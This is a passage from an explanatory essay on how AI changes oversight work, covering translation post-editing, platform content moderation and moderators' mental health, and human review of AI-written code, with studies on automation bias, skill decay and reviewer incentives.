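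Whether a client still pays for checking depends on how often the draft is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Post-editing a 3,000-word contract at €0.06 a word costs €180. If a serious mistake would cost the client €20,000 and the post-editor catches every one, the check is worth buying when more than about one draft in 110 contains such a mistake. If better software cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the check is worth buying only when a mistake would cost more than €180,000. The post-editor's work is no easier, but it is worth less to most clients. She would keep the contracts, package leaflets and court documents and lose the manuals and product descriptions.

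A client could also set a confidence threshold and send a post-editor only the sentences that score below it. But the contract clause with the wrong deadline is fluent and uses common words, so the software might well score it highly, in which case the post-editor would never see it. The post-editor would get a series of awkward sentences without the rest of the document.

A marketing translator quoted by CIOL describes the future role as "a risk management job," in which the translator spots text that is technically correct but culturally wrong for a market. It could pay well, because clients would pay to avoid trouble rather than by the word. But there would be far fewer of these jobs, and beginners could not do them.

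Beginners used to learn on simple texts, which clients now leave to the machine. Among European freelancers with less than two years' experience, the share who considered translation a viable career fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. Of the 48 respondents to Bowker and Rodrigues's Quebec survey who could supervise students on work placements, AI had made 13 unwilling to do so, 10 less willing and 7 more willing. The association requires a placement in the degrees that lead to its certified title, so fewer supervisors would eventually mean fewer certified translators to check what the machines produce.

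## Content moderation, where people get what the classifier cannot settle

Automation has a better chance of improving moderators' jobs than translators', because translators lost the writing they had trained for, while few moderators would miss the spam and beheading videos that software can take over. Whether their jobs improve depends on which posts software leaves to people and how many of the worst ones each remaining moderator has to watch.

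### One video on its way through a platform

Suppose a user in northern Nigeria posts a video of several men beating another man, with a caption in Hausa. The platform first checks the file against a database of material it has already banned and blocks it if it matches. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a 2025 Bloomberg story, describes how this keeps videos of mass shootings from returning. Matching is especially useful against images of child abuse because people copy and pass them on. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's apps sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), over 2 million of these concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. Without matching, moderators might have to look at every copy.

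The video of the beating is new, so it goes on to a classifier, software that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Older classifiers often fail on satire and new slang, and platforms are now adding large language models, which are supposed to handle context better. Either kind can probably tell that the video shows violence. But a platform may allow a clip that condemns an attack and ban one that celebrates it, and here only the caption shows which kind this is. If the software's confidence falls below a set threshold, the platform sends the video to a person.

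Moderators also get posts that users report and removals that users contest. TikTok told Singapore's media regulator that software reviews every video first and that people add context it may miss. *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* (Gatchalian, 2025) reports that TikTok flagged 1.6 million videos a day in early 2025 and that software removed 85 percent of them before a person saw them. The other 15 percent came to about 240,000 videos a day.

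Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). A disturbing video can take longer. Other people scroll past, but a moderator has to watch to the end and find exactly where the video breaks a policy, according to a former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). In the Nigerian example, the moderator has to watch the beating even though the software's uncertainty is limited to a few words of Hausa.

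If she removes the video, the user can appeal, and the platform reviews the decision. Her decision may also help train the next model. Moderators do some of this training work directly. Kevin, a Nigerian who screens African videos for a TikTok contractor, told Bloomberg under a pseudonym that he answered yes-or-no questions about a fight, such as whether the person raised a hand, whether it came down at a particular speed, and whether there was blood.

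Other people audit the system. Meta's reviewers label samples of posts so that the company can estimate how much of what users see breaks the rules. In late 2025 the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from at most 0.07 percent of views to at least 0.09 percent, and Meta attributed the increase to better training and procedures for its reviewers. Meta is starting to use AI for this measurement too. Policy staff write the rules, and specialists handle the most serious cases, such as reports to the police. Red-teamers, who try to provoke AI models into producing harmful material, do related work and have similar exposure to such material, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

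### Whether each moderator sees more of the worst

Many people expect the posts left for human moderators to become more disturbing as software improves. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 posts a day to review. Of these, 6,000 are spam and other dull material, 1,000 are graphic and clearly against the rules, 500 are graphic but may or may not break the rules, and 2,500 are similarly unclear but not graphic, such as possible insults. A moderator reviews 500 posts a day.

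| What software settles | Posts left to people | Graphic posts among them | Moderators needed | Graphic posts per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 75 |
| Spam | 4,000 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Spam and clear graphic posts | 3,000 | 500 | 6 | 83 |
| Clear graphic posts only | 9,000 | 500 | 18 | 28 |

Removing the spam more than doubles the number of graphic posts each moderator sees, because the same 1,500 go to fewer people. When software also handles the clear graphic posts, each moderator sees about as many as at the start, and the total that people see falls by two-thirds. If doubtful posts take twice as long as the others and the employer allows that time, the platform needs 12 moderators instead of six, and each sees half as many graphic posts, about 42.

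So the expectation fits a platform that has automated only the dull part. Platforms have used software against spam for years, and now use it for more of the graphic material too. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta (2026) listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the work better suited to technology.

No published study seems to have measured what moderators see before and after such a change. The closest evidence is a figure from TikTok, which told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60 percent fewer videos under its policy on shocking and graphic content as software took on more of them. This is encouraging, but the figure counts removals across the whole workforce, not how many graphic videos people watched and left up or how many each moderator watched in an hour.

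Total human removals have also fallen steeply. TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, and automation detected and removed all but about 23 million of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the second quarter of 2026 it removed more than 188 million, over 97 percent by automation, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). People therefore removed fewer than 6 million, a drop of about three-quarters in half a year. If human removals of graphic videos fell by 60 percent while all human removals fell by 75 percent, the graphic share of human removals would rise by 60 percent.

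Moderators describe both kinds of leftover work. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses, and she listed pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. According to the Bloomberg story, software can recognize skimpy underwear but makes no exception for someone beside a pool, and it may classify a gamer's "I'm going to kill you" as a death threat. Some of the hardest cases involve adults who groom children using harmless-sounding phrases such as "Let's party," which moderators said they could recognize more reliably than software.

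### What the work does to people

The most careful study of moderators' mental health is *I've Seen Enough* by Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or gave technical support there. The Seattle participants answered the same questionnaires and also had diagnostic interviews with trained clinical interviewers.

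| Group | How the researchers assessed them | PTSD | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | Questionnaire | 26% | 48% |
| 19 Seattle moderators | Questionnaire | 26% | 42% |
| 19 Seattle moderators | Interview | 5% (one person) | 16% (three people, any current mood disorder) |
| 26 Seattle support workers and labelers | Questionnaire | 15% | 31% |
| 26 Seattle support workers and labelers | Interview | 0% | 0% (any current mood disorder) |

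A questionnaire score above the clinical cutoff indicates a probable disorder, not a diagnosis. The interviews found one case of PTSD, while the questionnaire had suggested five. The interviews still found more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group, though below clinical levels on average. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is based on three people.

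Ten of the 26 comparison workers drank at hazardous levels, compared with two of the 19 moderators. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been ill already. Eleven of the 19 had suffered major depression at some point in their lives.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. That high response rate makes it much less likely that only distressed moderators answered. About 24 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35 percent in the same research group's earlier surveys, which had recruited anonymous volunteers online. The rate may be lower because the sample was better or because this company treats its moderators better.

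The two studies seem to conflict on whether exposure matters. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. People who saw it even less often did no better than the weekly and monthly group. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day spent on distressing content. But most of their moderators spent around four hours or less a day on it, probably because employers cap the time, so the study was unlikely to detect a link.

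Moving someone from daily to weekly exposure plausibly helps more than cutting an hour from each day. But neither study can show what would happen if an employer changed one person's queue, because both compare people whose exposure already differed. When Gauthier and colleagues reassessed the Seattle group three months later, the hours people had spent on distressing content at the start did not predict their symptoms. They also found that people who rated their workplace's support for wellness poorly were more depressed, in both the international and the Seattle groups, which suggests that the employer matters as well as the content.

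For some people, moderating bad posts is easier to live with than answering angry callers. Of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had come from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing, though those who found moderation unbearable may have quit before the survey.

### Blurring the pictures

An employer can also soften the material that people still have to see. Meta lets its reviewers blur images or turn them gray, and *HateBuffer* tries a similar idea on text by modifying hate speech for the moderators who review it.

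Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested whether graying or blurring images reduces harm to the people who review them. They recruited 309 people online, and each judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, against rules modeled on Facebook's. Participants were randomly split into thirds, who saw the images unchanged, in gray or blurred. All three groups felt worse afterward, and the format made no clear difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories in the following minutes. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy percent chose unchanged images, and those who chose gray or blurred ones did no better.

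People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which might cancel the benefit. But few participants had worked as moderators, and one session is very different from months of work. In an earlier trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, which Lewitzka and colleagues review, real moderators reported better moods after two weeks with gray images and worse moods after two weeks with blurred ones. Neither format reduced their negative feelings. The moderators also found the blur frustrating, understandably, since it hides the doubtful details they have to judge.

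Taking a graphic post out of the human queue altogether is more certain to spare the moderator. It also removes the need for her.

### Meta and TikTok cut their moderators

For years Meta paid outside companies such as Accenture to supply moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on these companies and more on AI. People would still design, train and evaluate the systems and make the most important decisions, such as judging appeals over disabled accounts and reporting crimes to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that experts will keep writing the policies, and that AI will take the lead only where it has consistently done better than the existing system in tests.

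By June, language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review, and Meta aimed to have them handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Another summary, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, says the models had already reached half in 2025. If the models took the quick requests, their share of the work may be much less than half.

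Meta reports that its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. A model with that average could still do much better than people on scams and worse on political satire in a language with few speakers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described roughly this problem to the Guardian. They said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

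*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams," some of them cut by half or two-thirds. People who expected to keep the important decisions may therefore have less time for each one. The insiders may have seen only the worst-hit teams, but Meta's test results do not address their concern, because the tests compare models with reviewers and do not measure how well a smaller staff handles the remaining cases.

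In 2025 TikTok also put more than 400 jobs at risk in its London trust and safety operation, which moderates content, according to LBC. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and investing in AI. In July 2026 it announced 300 job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, RMIT reports.

TikTok argues that automation protects moderators as well as users. A British parliamentary committee asked for evidence that the London job cuts would not put users at greater risk, but its chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had not provided any, according to Nation.Cymru. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, says that AI and lower-paid workers overseas are replacing the London staff (Workplace Journal, *TUC urges TikTok to "come clean" as MPs investigate AI-driven job cuts*, 2025).

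### Twelve of thirteen moderators

In 2025 Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators, and 12 said that the AI tools they had to use made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who worked for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the software's suggestions were wrong about 80 percent of the time, so she and her colleagues ignored them. Another moderator, Kevin, said the software failed up to 70 percent of the time. It might circle a young child's face and label the child as 17, and he had to correct the label.

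These estimates are compatible with Meta's claim that its models beat people. Suppose software handles 1,000 posts, classifies 950 of them correctly and passes 50 to a moderator with a suggestion for each. If 35 of the suggestions are wrong, she sees a tool that fails 70 percent of the time, although it was wrong about only 3.5 percent of all posts. Suggestions that are usually wrong in the cases she gets don't help her, and the employer could stop showing them.

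Thirteen people is a small sample, and the tools they used are now more than a year old. But their complaints about workload are more specific than their error estimates, and better software would not necessarily resolve these complaints. Kevin's corrections took time from more urgent videos. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator at one of Meta's contractors, said the software's mistaken removals led to more appeals. As with warehouse targets and word rates, his employer did not adjust his daily quota to the new mix of work.

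### Appeals and the European rule

Appeals may become a large part of the work left to people. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok put back 8.4 million videos after a further review, about one in 21 of those it had removed. That is more than a third of the number of removals not made by automation in the same quarter. The figures do not show how many of the reviews people did.

Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people post each quarter. Even a tenth of that rate would mean 20 million wrong removals for every 200 billion posts. Each of these could lead to a complaint, as could many correct removals.

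Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to contest a removal, a suspension or a refusal to act on their report. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Small companies are largely exempt. The rule goes further than Meta's public promise, which mentions appeals against disabled accounts but not appeals over single posts.

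The rule guarantees some human work but sets no minimum time for each complaint. A reviewer who approves several of a model's recommendations a minute might satisfy the wording, but her job would then be closer to bulk review than to expert judgment.

The Act also requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish how many people moderate content for their EU service, listed by language, and to describe these moderators' qualifications and training. X reported 1,486 moderators, half as many as in 2023, according to the Bloomberg story. Figures that companies publish elsewhere are hard to compare with this one. In a filing under a Californian law, TikTok claimed more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide at the end of 2023, which probably includes many people who are not moderators. The headcounts are useful for tracking one company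 over time, but they don't show how long people spend on each post or what they have to look at.

### Who gets the better jobs

Bulk review is shrinking, but the companies say they will keep or add people in policy, AI evaluation and difficult cases, which need more skill. Fortune (2024) describes TikTok job advertisements for policy managers who would draft and analyze the rules on shocking and graphic content in the United States and Canada. Applicants needed "resilience and commitment to self-care," so even the people who write the rules have to see some of the material.

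In Autor and Thompson's model, software that handles the obvious posts should raise moderators' pay, because fewer people can judge the rest. Judging the Nigerian video takes fluent Hausa and knowledge of local politics and the platform's rules. Kevin and another Nigerian moderator whom Bloomberg interviewed each know about half a dozen languages. But Meta says its new systems can learn local slang quickly and cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. If they work as well as Meta hopes, this knowledge will be less scarce.

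No figures seem to track moderators' pay as their work changed. In the pay data from Gauthier and colleagues, location seems to matter at least as much as the task. Among the international moderators, 79 percent earned $30,000 a year or less, though 81 percent had a bachelor's degree. Among the Seattle moderators, 58 percent earned $90,000 or more, and a similar share had degrees. Both groups reviewed pornography, terrorism and child abuse. The cost of living accounts for part of the gap, and the Seattle group was more likely to work directly for a big technology company.

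Meta plans to strengthen its own specialized teams while it drops outside contractors. Telus, one of those contractors, cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in April 2025. An RMIT newsletter reports that Meta ended a contract in Kenya in February 2026, which put more than 1,000 people who labeled data for AI out of work. It also cites the Economist as saying that advertisements for data labelers with doctorates are now fairly common.

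Neither company appears to have said how many displaced moderators moved into the specialist roles. A few probably did, since judging posts is good preparation for writing rules or testing a model. But moderators employed by contractors in Nairobi or Barcelona have no internal route to a job at Meta, and they lose their positions when the contract ends, however well they did the work.

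## How well people can oversee a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft, that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they can, then expect an operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for failures that rarely happen, and when one does happen, operators need skills they no longer practice. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because it fails less often and gives operators less practice.

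Post-editors and content moderators do oversight work, which means checking, approving or correcting what a machine produces. Programmers now do a lot of it too. In code review, an engineer reads a change to a program and approves it before it goes live. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it.

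Suppose an AI agent adds a page where customers can download their invoices. The code checks that the customer is logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs, so a customer who changes the number at the end of the web address can read someone else's invoice. The automated tests pass because each one requests the customer's own invoice. The reviewer sees forty tidy lines that do what was requested, and to find the bug she has to realize that a check is missing. Rajpal argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the code, just as fixing a fluent mistranslation can be harder than translating from scratch.

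### Watching for something that rarely happens

People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cites studies from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

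Unlike someone watching a dial, a code reviewer sets her own pace and sees something new in every change. The half-hour limit therefore probably applies better to someone monitoring several AI agents as they work than to someone reading what they produced. But a reviewer can still approve changes without paying attention, just as an operator can fill in a log without paying attention.

A person overseeing a machine can also pay attention and still be wrong because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

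| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions, no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and hospital systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But the high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the effect, since a radiologist who sees an error every few cases has more reason to be suspicious than one who sees an error every few months.

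Readers can also trust a machine too much when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its cases contained many more errors than usual. Still, an engineer whose software marks suspicious lines of code could easily make a similar mistake by checking those lines and skimming the rest.

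People may defer to human experts as readily as to machines. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or a machine. Engineers may also approve a respected colleague's change after a quick look, but an AI can write hundreds of changes a day, far more than any colleague.

### What it costs to make checking worthwhile

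Even a reviewer who could find every fault needs a reason to look. Suppose that checking a small change costs her 10 cents' worth of time and effort, which is about 12 seconds at $30 an hour, and that a check always finds the fault if there is one. Her employer pays her a reward for each fault she catches. If *c* is the cost of a check and *e* is the share of changes that are faulty, checking is worth her while only if

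*reward × e ≥ c, so reward ≥ c ÷ e*

The reward has to be at least $1 when one change in ten is faulty, and at least $100 when one in 1,000 is.

The employer pays the $100 reward only once in 1,000 changes, and the average cost is 10 cents a change at any error rate. But to pay it, the employer has to know which faults the reviewer caught. Often it knows only whether the finished program works, so it can pay only for changes that turn out to be sound, and nearly all of those would have been sound without a check.

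| Faulty changes | Smallest effective reward | Cost per 1,000 changes, paying for each fault caught | Cost per 1,000 changes, paying for each sound change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $100 | $100,000 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1 ÷ *e*. More elaborate rules that depend only on which results were right can't avoid the problem either, though the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues derive for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1 ÷ *e*.

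An employer may therefore give up on checks that would be worth making. Suppose a fault that reaches customers costs the company $1,000. If one change in 1,000 is faulty, a check saves $1 on average and takes 10 cents of effort. But paying for sound changes costs $100 per change, so the company loses less by letting the faults through. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.01 percent of changes are faulty, but paying for sound changes is worthwhile only above 1 percent.

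According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon think a rational company might delay a better system, accept occasional failures without any human check, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

In a model by James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of Dartmouth College, oversight is worst when AI is of intermediate quality. Shumsky explains the model in Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. People check a system that is predictably bad, and a perfect one doesn't need checking. In between, workers are tempted to pass on the output unread because they don't bear the full consequences of its mistakes. Improving the AI at this stage can lower a company's profits, because the temptation grows and the company has to pay more to counter it.

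*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a model in which tiny differences in people's ability to check can lead to sharply different behavior. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, each check costs a reviewer 10 cents, and she earns $1.80 for each fault she finds. If she finds 60 percent of faults, she earns 10.8 cents per check on average, so she checks everything. A colleague who finds 50 percent earns only 9 cents per check, so he checks nothing.

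These models describe people who care only about money and effort. Most engineers have a salary, and their name is on the changes they approve, so some will check carefully without a bonus. But a manager who counts approvals per day is in effect discouraging this. Poorly designed incentives also distort behavior and can make decisions worse, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) note in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A bonus also doesn't help when a reviewer reads faulty code carefully and still thinks it is correct.

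### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Bainbridge's other problem is that operators have to take over when the machine stops. A practiced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the practiced operator adjusts like a beginner. Operators also step in when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. And they don't know what the plant has been doing, whereas those who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Similarly, an engineer whose AI agents break down at night may have to repair a program she approved but didn't write.

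The most discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors still did some examinations without the software, and the share of these in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before it arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. If the whole drop was a loss of skill, then in about one in 17 of the later examinations the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before the software arrived.

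That is far from certain, because the study was observational. The researchers didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centers. The fall remained after they adjusted for the differences they could measure. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that doesn't show whether the loss lasts.

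A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
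| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved with the AI, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Both studies, which Yuichi Mori worked on, may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians worked without it for a whole phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues also thought that doctors had become less motivated and focused without the AI, and people can regain focus faster than they can relearn a skill.

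But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors. The AI hadn't helped them, so they had little reason to depend on it. The estimate is also imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other workers may fail to acquire a skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the engineers who used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer does. Singh and colleagues add that the assistant saved little time on average. The trial was randomized, so the AI caused the difference, but it covered only one session and can't show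 whether engineers catch up after a few months on the same program.

Shumsky says early research suggests that engineers who ask the AI for explanations and argue with it learn more than those who copy what it writes. A reviewer who only approves finished code may not have these exchanges.

Skills can fade over longer periods even without modern AI. A 2018 study described in Scientific American followed accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People also overestimate what they can check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experts rely too heavily on AI just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in a language she doesn't know.

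Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run plants by hand, so they relied on skills that their successors would never have. The senior engineers who review AI-written code today similarly learned by writing code themselves.

### When a company keeps people in practice

Practice costs money now and pays off later, if at all. Singh and colleagues model this with a worker who is less productive than the AI when the AI works. The company chooses how much of the work goes through her. More involvement lowers output today, because she is slower or makes more mistakes than the AI, but it keeps up the skill the company needs when the AI fails. Her skill changes from one period to the next as follows:

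*new skill = skill + (1 − π) × [h × (φπ + γ) − γ] × (AI's level − skill)*

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, *h* is the share of the work she is involved in, γ is how fast an unused skill fades and φ is how fast practice builds it. Her skill stays the same when the part in square brackets is zero, which happens when

*h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)*

Singh and colleagues use 0.3 for γ and 0.5 for φ in several of their illustrations. With those values, a worker has to be involved in 60 percent of the work to maintain her skill if her AI fails 40 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. These exact numbers aren't based on data. The pattern comes from the assumption that people learn most from an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails. That seems too pessimistic for programming, where an engineer can practice on any change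 by writing it herself, whether or not the AI would have got it wrong.

As AI failures become rarer, the company will involve a worker less because it will seldom need her. If workers can't leave, the company gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they improve. It aims to give workers just enough skill to cope when the AI fails.

If workers can change jobs and all companies pay the same wage for the same skill, some workers will choose the company where they learn more. In the second of the model's two periods, companies then give the most practice to people who are nearly as good as the AI, because further skill helps those workers most in the job market and their practice reduces output the least.

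But a skilled worker can also take her skill to a competitor. In one numerical example with two identical companies, one trains its people and the other doesn't, and the one that doesn't earns about 4 percent more per worker by hiring people the other has trained. When workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches them, both companies give them less practice than a company whose workers can't leave would. A firm could therefore have sensible reasons to neglect its reviewers' skills, even if the industry would later run short of people who can read code.

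No one has yet tested the model against data, and it leaves out the damage from a failure that nobody can repair. A bank or hospital that took this damage into account would keep more people in practice than the model predicts.

### When a person adds to a better machine

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many experiments on people working with AI. As Singh and colleagues summarize the study, a person and an AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger one. Many companies keep a person in the process because they assume that the two together do better than either alone.

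A reviewer corrects some of the machine's mistakes but also overrules it in some cases where it was right. Suppose she reviews 1,000 changes, repairs 60 percent of the faults, and breaks 2 percent of the sound changes by "correcting" them.

| Faults in the AI's changes | Faults she misses | Faults she adds | Faults after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
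| 1 | 0 or 1 | 20 | about 20 |

She improves the program only while more than about 3 percent of the AI's changes are faulty. In general, a person helps if

*error rate × share of errors she fixes > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers she spoils*

As the machine improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct answers to overturn by mistake. A reviewer whose rates of doing each stayed the same would go from useful to harmful.

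Code reviewers are less likely than most overseers to wrongly overrule the machine, because a reviewer who doubts a change can run it before she touches it. A wrong objection then wastes an hour instead of creating a fault. Doctors have no such test for most diagnoses. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, whereas GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but the doctors may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. They worked on written cases rather than real patients, and with a model now several generations old. Better models have probably widened the gap between what a doctor could gain by deferring to the model and what she gains by consulting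 it.

Results have been better in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial does not show how much the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

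Sánchez offers an explanation for the difference. Screening software points at a spot on an image, which a radiologist can judge quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This is a hypothesis, but it makes sense for code too. If a tool points out one unprotected page, a reviewer can confirm the problem in a minute. If an agent rewrites 2,000 lines, she would have to repeat much of the reasoning behind the changes to check them.

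A person can also help by having information the machine lacks. In a 2023 experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' work on average, because the radiologists combined them badly with what they already knew. Information about the patient's context did improve their work. For the invoice page, an engineer who has talked to the billing department might know that parent companies are allowed to see their subsidiaries' bills. An agent that has read only the code may not have that information.

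Supervisors may also never find out whether they are helping. De Véricourt and Gürkan (2026) show that people who check a machine's decisions can fail to learn whether it judges better than they do, because of how they choose what to verify. Bainbridge argued earlier, in writing about control rooms, that if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the person who is supposed to check its decisions has "an impossible task."

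### Remedies and what they achieve

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Rajpal cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that design features that make people think before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance. A radiologist can rate an image in advance fairly quickly. An engineer would have to do the whole job to write the invoice page in advance, but she can write down what has to be true of it, such as "only the owner can open an invoice," and then look for the line of code that makes it true. The oil company Shell has its early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

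Planted errors deal with the incentive problem more directly. Yin and colleagues propose that an employer plant faults in a small share of the AI's output and pay the worker a bonus for each one she catches. She can't tell them from real faults, so she has to check everything. If 5 percent of changes contain a planted fault and a check costs 10 cents, the bonus has to be at least $2, however good the AI is. That comes to $100 for 1,000 changes. Paying for sound results instead would cost $100,000 when one change in 1,000 is faulty.

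In experiments with people labeling data, a method that plants faults in the AI's work gave more accurate results for the same money than the standard alternatives, but those experiments don't show how engineers would react. The planted faults have to look like the AI's own, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. Reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected helps. In code review, the system must also remove any planted fault that the reviewer misses before the change goes live.

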